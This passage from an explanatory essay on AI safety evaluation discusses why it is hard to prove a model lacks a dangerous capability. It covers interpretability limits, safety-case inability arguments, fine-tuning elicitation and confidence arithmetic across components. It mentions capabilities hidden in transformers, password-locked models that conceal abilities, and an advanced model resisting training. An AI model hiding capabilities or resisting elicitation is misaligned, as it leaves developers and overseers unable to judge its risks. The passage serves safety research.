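M can receive too many inputs to test them all, and even a nearly complete account of its weights might miss a capability. If researchers could explain 99.9% of M's parameters, 8 million would remain unexplained. The transformers in which Greenblatt and colleagues hid a capability had only 18 million parameters, so 8 million may be enough to hold a small one. The unexplained part would matter less if researchers could remove it and M still worked normally, but they would then have shown only that the reduced model lacked the capability.

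Palumbo and colleagues note that attempts to explain a model completely have mostly focused on toy models trained for a single algorithmic task. Joshi and colleagues describe a shift among some researchers towards "pragmatic interpretability", which aims to improve measurable results instead of explaining a model's behaviour from its internals. That may produce useful tools, but it won't provide the complete account that this kind of absence claim requires.

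### What safety cases accept as evidence

Developers deciding whether to release a model may need to claim that it lacks a capability. They can make this claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes one type, the inability argument, in which developers argue that a system could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards.

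The main evidence is failure on "proxy tasks", which are safer tests of abilities that a dangerous plan would require, such as answering basic questions about developing biological weapons. The developer has to show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it, and that the model won't acquire it after release. They also have to argue that their testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people who might misuse the model.

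Clymer and colleagues regard training on demonstrations as the best way to test whether a model lacks a capability, and treat a failure of reinforcement learning as weaker evidence of absence. The experiments with password-locked models support that ranking. But Clymer and colleagues warn that training on demonstrations can also miss a capability if the model would solve the task differently from the demonstrations, the examples are too few or too similar, the optimisation fails, or an advanced model resists the training. They say researchers don't yet have a good understanding of when to trust the method.

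They recommend leaving a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the task. If M couldn't tell who was older even when the two people were born a century apart and the question stated both years, a small improvement in prompting would be unlikely to make it good at the original questions. But M gets 95% right when the years are in the question, so the claim that it lacks the capability has very little margin of safety.

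Inability arguments are hard to make with high confidence because they depend on many claims at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part has seven components. If they are independent and the argument needs all of them, 95% confidence in each gives only about 70% confidence in the conclusion. Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion would require 99.3% confidence in each component. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could lower this requirement.

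Clymer and colleagues discuss interpretability as a way to detect dangerous reasoning in a model that may be capable of harm, and don't list it among their inability arguments. They rate its practicality as weak to moderate. They think it could in principle provide strong evidence, but a developer would have to show that no dangerous reasoning was happening anywhere in the model, and the available tools might not be precise enough to detect it.
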